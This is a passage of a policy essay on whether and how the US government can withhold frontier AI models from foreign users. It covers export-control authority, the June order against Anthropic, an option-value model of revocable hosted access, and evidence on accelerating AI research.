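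OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how this could delay a model without a legal order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and gave their names to the government. It said it had done so at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

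Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. It had been discussing its plans with the government for some time and described the limited preview as the best path to a wider release within weeks. HSF Kramer similarly warns that a company that stays out of the framework risks a last-minute export control.

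A request helps a government keep its option open because nobody has to decide whether access is an export, and the company can prepare for the delay. But the preview held GPT-5.6 back from most Americans as well as from foreigners, so by itself it did not help the United States keep a lead. It would become a way to withhold models from other countries if the government and a developer agreed to limit a model permanently to partners who were nearly all American. Just Security warns that the order does not rule this out, because the partners' privileged access has no end date. If companies agree to requests partly because they fear an export order, a court ruling against such orders would make requests less effective too.

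Outsiders know very little about how the arrangement works. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, while companies struggled to understand the programme. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. This matters to a British ministry deciding whether to build a service on the next American model.

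### What the November rule removed and what it left

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. That text included a control on model weights, which appeared on the list of controlled items under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, confirms that the repeal removed 4E091, along with a companion provision that extended American control to certain weights produced abroad.

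The formal default has changed, though little has changed in practice. Technology that is not on the control list can usually go to most countries without a licence. An American developer could therefore copy its best model to the servers of a customer in India, apparently without asking permission. The Diffusion Rule would have presumed refusal for such an export. The Commerce Department could stop the transfer with an is-informed letter only if it heard about the deal in time.

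The powers Lutnick used in June do not depend on 4E091, and Holland & Knight does not list either among the repealed provisions. The department can therefore still write to a developer, though the same doubts about hosted access would remain. It could also issue a public control that applies to every company. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in the list of controlled items, once officials have worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. Developers would then know in advance which of their models were likely to need a licence.

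The November rule also created new powers over chips, and one of these could affect who gets to use a model. The rule limits computing power for Chinese companies, and Holland & Knight quotes the bureau's explanation that this limit also counts power rented to a customer who is "providing SI models" to such a company. SI is the administration's term for AI. If an American developer rents space in a Norwegian data centre and sells access to its model from there to a car maker in Shanghai, those sales could create a problem for whoever supplies or owns the chips.

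WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, so the rule could cover quite small businesses. But the threshold is based on computing power, and the rule doesn't distinguish between a frontier model and a three-year-old one. It therefore can't be used to withhold the newest model from China while allowing the sale of an older one. It also doesn't apply to models served from data centres in the United States.

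The chip rule may raise the same question about authority as the June order, given the bureau's earlier guidance on cloud services. But it has a firmer basis, because the chips are physical goods sent abroad and the bureau treats a forbidden change in their use as a new transfer. When Anthropic uses a computer in Virginia to answer a question, it sends no goods anywhere. A court could therefore accept the chip rule without accepting that the government may control access to Fable.

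The bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. According to National Law Review, the rule's power to notify individual companies covers chips and related items but is not a general power over models.

### What a usable option requires

To withhold a model from some foreigners without taking it from everyone, a government needs legal authority, a way to identify users, secure weights, and a provider under its jurisdiction that hosts the model. Published criteria are less essential for withholding itself, but companies and customers cannot plan without them.

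Hosting is the United States' greatest advantage in withholding models, because American companies still host most of the country's strongest ones. In June Anthropic cut off its customers within hours, including those who reached its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This advantage would weaken if developers began delivering copies of their best weights to foreign customers, as some buyers in the exports programme may want.

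The government's legal authority to withhold models is adequate for weights but doubtful for hosted access. In the short term the doubt may not matter much, because Anthropic obeyed the order before negotiating, and most companies would probably do the same. It would matter more if a ban lasted a year, because customers would have time to sue, and the government would have to defend its reading of the regulations against its own earlier opinions.

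Identity checks were the most obvious gap in June. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an attempt to comply with the order. The company would still have to verify that data. A short list such as Annex A avoids most of that work. But under the deemed-export rule, even an approved American company has to know which of its employees are foreign, unless the government exempts them as it did on 26 June. An order based on the customer's country of business would be easier to carry out than one that covers every foreign person, though it would miss a foreign agent using an American company's account.

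It is hard to judge how secure the weights are. The Diffusion Rule would have set conditions for storing controlled weights abroad, but the November repeal removed them without replacing them with another standard for weights. Protection now depends largely on what each company chooses to do. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could use the model without an account, so even a perfectly enforced ban on hosted access would not be enough to withhold it.

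The government has not published criteria for withholding a model. Lutnick did not explain in June how dangerous a jailbreak had to be before he would act, and the later framework is secret. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government resorts to emergency export controls and private pressure because it has neither a standard way to evaluate models nor a range of smaller remedies. Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft a way of scoring jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure, at least according to Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models could do the same things.

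A scale for jailbreaks would help with recalls like the one in June. Officials would need separate criteria, covering capability and which countries or customers may have a model, to decide when to withhold one that works as intended but gives foreigners too much of the American lead. The government has published no such criteria.

### A power that can be turned on American companies

A government that can cut off a company's foreign customers overnight has a great deal of power over that company, and groups across the political spectrum object to this. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asks whether officials now have a "kill-switch for American AI labs" whenever someone finds a vulnerability. The digital rights group EFF argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic since the company resisted demands to let the military use its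 models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled on the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she found officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics."

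Lin did not rule on the export order, and a bad motive in one dispute does not prove a bad motive in the other. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon and had signed a contract for classified work. That suggests officials were genuinely worried about cyberattacks. But neither a company that receives an unexplained letter nor its customers can tell a real emergency from a grudge. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other, or delaying a laboratory that competes with one his family has invested in. Nobody has shown that either has happened, though a secret framework might make it difficult to find out.

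Supporters of a discretionary power reply that some risks are too urgent for ordinary procedure. A method of getting attack code out of a model can spread online in an afternoon, while a regulation with public comment takes months. Officials may also be unable to publish their reasons without revealing the method. Many critics of the June order accept part of this argument. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism.

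Urgency justifies a fast decision, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the decision unexplained afterwards. By 15 June Anthropic's technical staff were meeting Commerce officials, and the order stayed in place for another fifteen days. The Commerce Department could have given at least a general account of the danger in that time. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the case for an emergency was weaker than officials suggested, though the claim comes from the company and not from the centre.

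The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this. Of these safeguards, access to the courts would probably help least with short orders. Legion sued eleven days after the shutdown, and the government lifted the order a week later, long before a judge would normally decide such a case. If orders expired after a few days unless the department gave written reasons, officials would face pressure sooner but could still act on a Friday evening.

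## What the option is worth and what it costs to keep

An option is a right, but not an obligation, to act later. Someone who buys a refundable train ticket pays extra for the option to cancel. She expects to travel, but she may learn before departure that her child is ill. If she could learn nothing new before the train left, she would have no reason to pay extra.

A government doesn't know today whether AI will advance quickly or slowly, but it expects to know more in a year or two. It can accept some lost sales and administrative trouble now to keep the option of withholding frontier models from foreigners then.

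### Holding the option and exercising it

Keeping this option and using it have different costs, though most public argument treats them as the same. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying its models to others and should keep them open to the world. Much of their evidence comes from the June shutdown, when Washington used the option without notice or published criteria. A reader could accept all of that evidence and still want American companies to keep their best weights on their own computers, know who their foreign customers are and have a lawful procedure ready for cutting some of them off, since none of these steps takes a model away from anyone.

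The Washington think tank CEPA also describes a cost of using the option. It warns that the damage from the June ban will be hard to undo, because the United States now has to persuade others that it is a reliable supplier. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a concern about keeping the option at all, which is that countries may turn to Chinese AI simply because Washington could withhold American models at will. Restraint would partly address CEPA's complaint. It would do less for Stimson's, because a customer choosing a supplier can't observe future restraint. To address that concern, Washington would have to accept binding limits on the power or give it up.

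Spending on the option in advance can also reduce the harm done by using it. If Anthropic had already been able to identify its foreign users in June, the same order would have hurt far fewer people.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, uses three tests from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal to judge whether a right to decide later is worth keeping. The right must be credible, the possible loss must be bounded, and the holder must have a meaningful decision to make later. The US government's right to revoke foreign access to hosted models is only partly credible, because its legal basis is doubtful. The loss is bounded only if foreigners cannot copy most of a model's ability before the government acts. If the government would never be willing to cut off Japan, it has no meaningful decision to make there, and whatever it gives up to keep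 that right against Japan is wasted.

### Why irreversible choices need a higher return

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of such an option for a piece of wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. In the first period, the owner decides whether to build, and building is permanent. By the second, the owner has learned what the building and the wilderness are each worth, and can choose again if the land is still empty.

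Analysts had usually replaced the unknown future values with their averages and picked the use with the higher result. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method undervalues leaving the land empty. An owner who waits can pick the better use once the future values are known, which on average is worth at least as much as committing in advance to the use that looks best. The difference is the option value, and it exists even for an owner who does not mind risk.

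Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He proved that planners who work from average outcomes make irreversible decisions too often, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Dixit and Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to business investment. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for better information, so the expected profit should cover the value of that chance as well as the cost of the factory. Fisher shows that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime.

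Publishing a model's weights, or copying them to a foreign customer, is like building on the land. The seller may later learn that the world is fast, but can no longer withhold the model. With hosted access, the seller earns money now and can still stop later, although customers keep whatever they have distilled by then. The land example has no exact counterpart to this. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) similarly distinguishes, within AI companies' own release plans, between cheap patches that a company can reverse and rarer, more expensive changes that it can't easily undo.

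The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. This applies to withholding models, even though a government can always start selling later. If the hospital chain in Peru signs with a Chinese supplier while American models are unavailable, it will not come back when Washington lifts the ban a year later.

### An invented example with three choices

The numbers in this example are invented. There are two periods, and the world is fast with probability p and otherwise slow. Everybody learns which at the end of the first period. Foreign sales are worth B = 5 in each period. Withholding the model completely is worth V = 20 to the country in a fast world and nothing in a slow one, so a country that has exported the weights loses 20 if the world is fast.

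Selling on revocable terms has a one-time cost of k = 1, which covers identity checks, security and any discount buyers demand. If the country sells hosted access for one period and then stops, it can still save a share r of V. Foreigners have already gained the rest by using and copying the model.

- Irreversible export brings in both periods' sales but loses V if the world is fast: 2B − pV.
- Withholding now gives up the first period's sales, and sales begin in the second period only if the world is slow: (1 − p)B.
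- Hosted access brings in the first period's sales minus the cost of the terms. In a slow world sales continue, and in a fast world they stop after part of V has leaked away: B − k + (1 − p)B − p(1 − r)V.

With a one in five chance of a fast world (p = 0.2) and r = 0.7, the results are:

| Choice | Slow world | Fast world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the weights irreversibly | 10 | −10 | 6 |
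| Withhold now | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Sell hosted access | 9 | −2 | 6.8 |

Hosted access has the highest average because it is never far behind the best choice, though in hindsight it is never the best choice itself. In a slow world the country would have earned slightly more by exporting the weights, and in a fast one it would have done better to withhold them from the start.

The option to revoke is worth 1.8 in this example. When the world is fast, the government saves 14 (70 percent of 20) by revoking access and loses 5 in sales, for a net gain of 9. This happens one time in five, so the option is worth a fifth of 9, or 1.8. Subtracting the option's cost of 1 leaves 0.8, which is the difference between 6.8 and 6.

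A government that held the same right but never learned which world it was in would get nothing from it. Revoking access would save 2.8 on average (a fifth of 14) but lose 5 in sales, so the government would keep selling. It would end up with 5, less than if it had exported the weights and avoided the cost of revocable terms.

Hosted access beats irreversible export only if r is above 0.5. The government pays 1 for an option that it uses one time in five, so each use has to bring a net gain of at least 5 to cover the cost. Each use also loses 5 in sales, so revoking access has to save at least 10 of the 20. If foreigners gain more than half of the advantage during the first period, the country does better to export the weights and not pay for the option. If r is below 0.25, the government wouldn't want to stop selling even in a fast world, because it would lose more in sales than it saved.

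With r at 0.7, the choice between hosted access and withholding now depends on p, the probability that the world is fast. In either world, hosted access brings in 4 during the first period, which is 5 in sales minus 1 for the terms. In a fast world, it also lets foreigners gain 6 of the 20, so the expected loss is 6p. Hosted access is therefore better when p is below two thirds, and withholding is better when p is above two thirds.

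With r still at 0.7, irreversible export is the best choice when p is below one ninth, or about 11 percent, because the government is then so unlikely to need the option that it isn't worth keeping.

These results depend heavily on V. Someone who thinks even a narrow lead could be decisive would find 20 much too low. If V is 100, the probability above which withholding beats hosted access falls from two thirds to about 13 percent, and withholding now becomes the best choice at p = 0.2. Someone can therefore think a fast world is unlikely and still want to withhold, because the loss would be so great.

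A company deciding for itself would count B and k in full but very little of V, since most of that loss falls on the rest of the country. This is the main reason for a government to be involved. The example also favors irreversible export by assuming that exporting the weights earns as much as selling hosted access. A developer can charge a foreign ministry for a copy of the weights, but publishing them earns little directly.

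### If the warning comes too late

In the example, the government learns for certain, and at a convenient moment, which world it is in. In practice, the evidence would be incomplete and disputed, and foreigners could keep copying the model while officials argued over the evidence. The longer they argued, the lower r would be.

Officials could also fail to recognise a fast world and keep selling. With the other numbers unchanged, they have to recognise it at least five times out of nine for hosted access to stay ahead of irreversible export. They could also raise a false alarm and cut off customers in a slow world, which loses 5 in sales. If they do this in more than one slow world in five, they wipe out the net gain of 0.8. The June order may have been a false alarm about a related danger, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws.

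Governments can do several things about late warnings. American officials may see a jump in ability before any foreign customer does, through the voluntary preview scheme. Governments can also publish in advance what evidence would lead them to withhold a model, which would save some time arguing later. And they can withhold the next model instead of trying to recover what has leaked from the current one. None of this helps much if a single model already on sale turns out to be decisive on its own.

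What the government learns may also depend on which choice it makes. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whatever the decision maker did, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". This seems roughly right for the speed of AI progress, since officials can follow what American laboratories are doing whether or not foreign customers have access. It fits misuse and distillation less well, because a provider learns how foreigners abuse a model partly by watching them use it, as Anthropic did when it detected the espionage campaign of 2025. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* finds a similar benefit in corporate pilot projects, which let a company pay to learn while leaving the bigger decision open. Hosted access therefore has a further advantage over withholding that the example leaves out.

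### As copies and substitutes spread

The option to withhold a particular model loses value as other developers catch up. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that withholding a model delays only those with no other route to a comparable capability. That group may shrink quickly. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. In the example, the revocable terms are no longer worth keeping once adequate substitutes push V below about 14.

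But a government with a successful AI industry has a new option with each generation of models. By the time another country has matched Mythos, the model worth withholding will be Mythos's successor. The government can then lift the restrictions on Mythos and stop paying to guard something that foreigners can get elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done something similar automatically, because it exempted models that open models had matched. The government could also reuse its identity checks and legal procedure for the next model instead of paying to build them from scratch.

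Withholding models works only while American companies keep producing models that others cannot quickly match. If the lag shrinks to a few weeks, the government might spend more time deciding to withhold a model than it could gain by withholding it.

The loss of value also gives developers a reason to publish late. A developer that sells hosted access for a year before publishing a model's weights loses far less value than one that publishes them on the first day. By the end of that year, the government may have learned whether the world is fast, and the model may no longer be near the frontier.

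### After the first use

The example covers only two periods, so it leaves out how using the option affects the cost of keeping it afterwards. Customers who have been through one shutdown will expect another. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from research on economic coercion that coercion drives targeted countries to look for alternatives, and that repeated use makes them leave faster.

Graylin and Rosenwasser regard two launches by competitors in June as responses to the order. The day after the order, Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as available to any company in any country. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order could have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Still, both companies evidently thought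 customers had become worried about losing access.

In the example, k can rise from 1 to 1.8 before irreversible export becomes the better choice. A government that expects to need the option again should therefore count any rise in k among the disadvantages of using it now. It should tolerate a minor danger that it would act on if this were its only chance to use the option.

How much k rises depends on what customers learn from how the government used its power. After an unexplained order against all foreigners, a Japanese bank has to assume it could lose its next model at any time. If the government had followed published criteria, exempted allies and given its reasons, the bank could have concluded that it was probably safe.

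Chicago Policy Review proposes an agreement with allies that would set out what determines the capability they receive, when Washington can restrict it and how they are protected from abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies with better access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents and limit whom they pass the technology to. The aim is to make revocation "an emergency safeguard rather than a routine instrument of leverage". This seems sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it would reassure customers, because the option has been fully used only once, without any of these features.

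### What buyers pay for a service that Washington can revoke

Buyers may also pay less for a service because they know a government could take it away, even if it never has. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is a better example of this than the June order, because the United States kept a power over it for several years without using it. The Pentagon had deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate through a feature called Selective Availability. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the satellites could still do it.

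Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2007 that a government advisory board thought keeping the feature was causing international mistrust while alternatives to GPS were emerging. That September, the US government decided to buy future satellites without it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said this would remove "a source of uncertainty" that had concerned civilian users around the world. The government's history of the feature, *Selective Availability*, says the decision made the 2000 policy permanent.

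By then other governments were building their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou at tens of billions of dollars and argue that the possibility of denial was enough to drive them. That is probably too strong for Russia and China, whose armed forces would have wanted their own satellites whatever Washington promised. Europe is better evidence, because most of the countries behind Galileo were American allies. They continued with it after 2007, which suggests that giving up a power late does not win back customers who have started to build an alternative.

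A foreign customer also has the option to wait. It can't recover the expense of training its staff and rebuilding its software around an American model, so it has a reason to delay until it knows whether the supply is reliable. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, suggests that stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives or interest rates when a government wants to encourage such investment. The bank in Warsaw might pay full price for an American model and still keep its software ready for a competitor's. Sales figures would then understate the cost of keeping the option to withhold, because the American company would not have gained the lasting customer that adoption-first supporters are counting on.

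Washington could reduce the discount that buyers demand by promising them a notice period, compensation or continued service for hospitals and power companies. But some of these promises would also make the option less useful. A notice period, for instance, gives foreigners longer to use and copy the model. In the example, with p at 0.2, a notice period that lowers r from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the option's value by 0.4, so it is worth offering only if it lowers k by more than 0.4.

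Washington would give up much less by promising never to revoke the previous generation of models. Anthropic's customers kept its older models in June, but they had no guarantee that they would. If Washington gave allies a written guarantee, the bank in Warsaw would know that at worst it would have to return to last year's model, and Washington could still withhold the newest one.

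## The case for withholding if progress is fast

If AI does begin to advance very quickly, the argument for denying foreigners the newest American models has four premises:

- AI ability will soon grow so fast that a lead of a few months matters greatly.
- Foreign access to the newest model passes on a real part of that lead.
- The government can recognise the moment in time to act.
- Withholding does not slow American developers more than it slows their rivals.

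The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. Just after the June order, Schneider (2026) interviewed Chris McGuire, one of the argument's main defenders, in *Emergency Pod*. McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said that limits on Chinese companies' access to American models were probably necessary already, but he thought the order was ad hoc and chaotic.

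### What a few months are worth

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce risks from AI, quotes the remark and adds that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a six-week delay to his company's next model "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), his reason was that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers.

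McGuire argues that being well ahead gives a country time to write careful rules for dangerous models and room to get some of them wrong, even if no one gains lasting dominance. Without a lead, he says, a country has to regulate in a hurry, as he thinks Washington did in June. He expects a large lead to matter more in a year than it does now.

Steady growth alone would not prove him right. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of pace, the time horizon. It times people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. That length has recently doubled about every four months, so a model six months behind the leader would manage tasks roughly a third as long. But that ratio stays the same as long as the trend holds, whether the two models manage tasks of one and three hours or one and three days.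 A lead gains value if growth speeds up, or if the leader's model becomes able to do something important that the follower's still can't.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and found signs that the company's progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's main conclusions. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks most of the acceleration today comes from using AI in research, and it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. If the pace has doubled, a six-month lead now represents as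 much progress as a one-year lead did before.

Anthropic also reported in September that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although its own models made those ratings. Zvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That was less than the doubling METR reported six weeks later.

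Also in September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework and a first for any of its models. Cyber operations are the clearest example of why months would matter.

There are good reasons to doubt that a take-off has begun. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but both findings could be right because developers also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

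Naam also compares benchmark results with records of actual work. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at 80 percent reliability. He puts the equivalent figure for real tasks inside AI companies at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjustments in the models' favour, and nine minutes for Google. Part of the difference arises because METR based its times on generally skilled programmers, and an expert may work up to ten times faster.

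METR's latest tests found a related weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially but that models did worse where a task needed judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks than the older ones, which had stopped giving reliable readings above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that progress is getting harder to measure.

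The evidence therefore supports faster progress under human direction better than it supports a loop that runs by itself. A lead of months would probably be decisive only with something close to that loop. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below half. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when events take longer. Publishing the best weights now would fail his first test, and a permanent ban on foreign access would fail his second.

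### What foreigners gain from access

Most foreign users do not reduce the American lead. A hospital chain in Peru that schedules its operations with the newest model does not bring any competing developer closer to the frontier. A foreign intelligence service can use the model to find software flaws, and it will still know about them after its account closes. But providers already try to block requests for such help from the general public, including Americans, so a ban by nationality mainly protects against failures of that filter.

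Foreign AI developers can gain more lasting benefits. They can copy part of a model's ability by distillation, which closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, according to an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. They can also use the model to write code, run experiments and check results, which improves their next model even if they copy nothing. McGuire says that American companies already speed up their research with their own models, and that "Chinese labs use US models to expedite theirs."

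OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, gives some idea of how much this help is worth. In March its agents succeeded on an estimated 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October on 46 percent. A developer whose agents were seven months behind might therefore get about half as many of these tasks done without human help, though some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to ask. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30 percent of the computing power and 40 percent of the staff.

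A Chinese developer would lose less than that if Washington withheld the newest model, because it could use an older one or its own. The only available figure for the difference between generations is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. A twelvefold gain also seems hard to reconcile with models that are improving only twice as fast.

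AI research looks much like other programming, so a filter like Fable's could hardly block it without making the product worse for everyone. The provider would have to identify the customer instead. Heavy research use is expensive, which makes these customers easier to identify. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. Five hundred foreign researchers working at that rate would spend $1.2 million a day. A provider should notice that spending on one account but might miss it if it were spread over a few hundred accounts in different names.

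All this supports withholding the newest models from foreign AI developers and intelligence services, but gives little support to banning access for everyone abroad. McGuire likewise wants restrictions on Chinese companies to be targeted enough that other people keep access to the model.

Other developers can also close part of the gap without any access to a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If a few pages of explanation could speed up other developers, so could an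 employee who changes jobs, and restrictions on customers would not prevent that.

### Signals that could trigger withholding

Time horizons are easy to turn into a trigger for withholding models, such as a doubling time below three months, but they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A sudden acceleration in measured time horizons might therefore mean only that models had reached a range where gains are easier.

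A government could instead rely on the thresholds that companies set for themselves. Anthropic has one for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. An official would still have to choose which statement to act on.

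The announcement may also have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before the November filing, and the government would have lost more than half of a six-month lead while waiting for the company to report the crossing.

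Success rates on real work, such as OpenAI's, are less artificial than benchmark scores, but they vary a great deal by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The average success rate could rise simply because researchers gave the agents more monitoring to do.

Tests of a particular danger are probably the least noisy signal. A "Critical" cyber rating concerns an ability that a government fears, and officials can repeat the tests themselves. The American preview scheme is designed for such testing. But a test of cyberattacks shows little about whether a model is speeding up AI research, which is what would turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

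Even specialists can miss a speed-up. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that the acceleration is visible only when the data include unreleased models. Officials who rely on public releases would therefore learn of a speed-up late.

The trigger in June was apparently a phone call that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made to officials about a jailbreak, not any of these measures. Officials may also have other motives. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A government that uses export controls to discipline companies will sometimes withhold models when no lead is at stake.

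Better information would help more than a better-designed threshold. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, a period that a qualified agency could extend. Officials could use that time to examine the model and decide whether foreigners should have it. They could also require two different kinds of evidence, such as an outside estimate of faster research and strong results on a dangerous task, which would reduce false alarms but delay the decision.

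### Who loses more time

Foreign sales help pay for the next model, so withholding takes money from the leader. In the short run the loss may be smaller than it looks. Amazon expects to be short of computing power for its customers this year and next, according to 80,000 Hours. Such a provider could sell waiting American customers the capacity that foreigners had been using. This would work only until supply caught up with demand, and only if investors stayed calm. McGuire wondered in June how much the market could bear if the government kept telling the three leading companies that they could not release anything stronger.

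Developers would also learn less from how people use their models, especially in languages few Americans speak. But American customers and the developers' own staff probably generate plenty of information about programming and AI research, the work that matters most if progress is fast.

An order against one company has a different effect, because its customers can switch to another American developer. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Anthropic chose that delay, but if the government imposed a similar one on a single company, the company might lose its lead while the country kept its own. Other developers would then learn not to draw attention to their strongest models.

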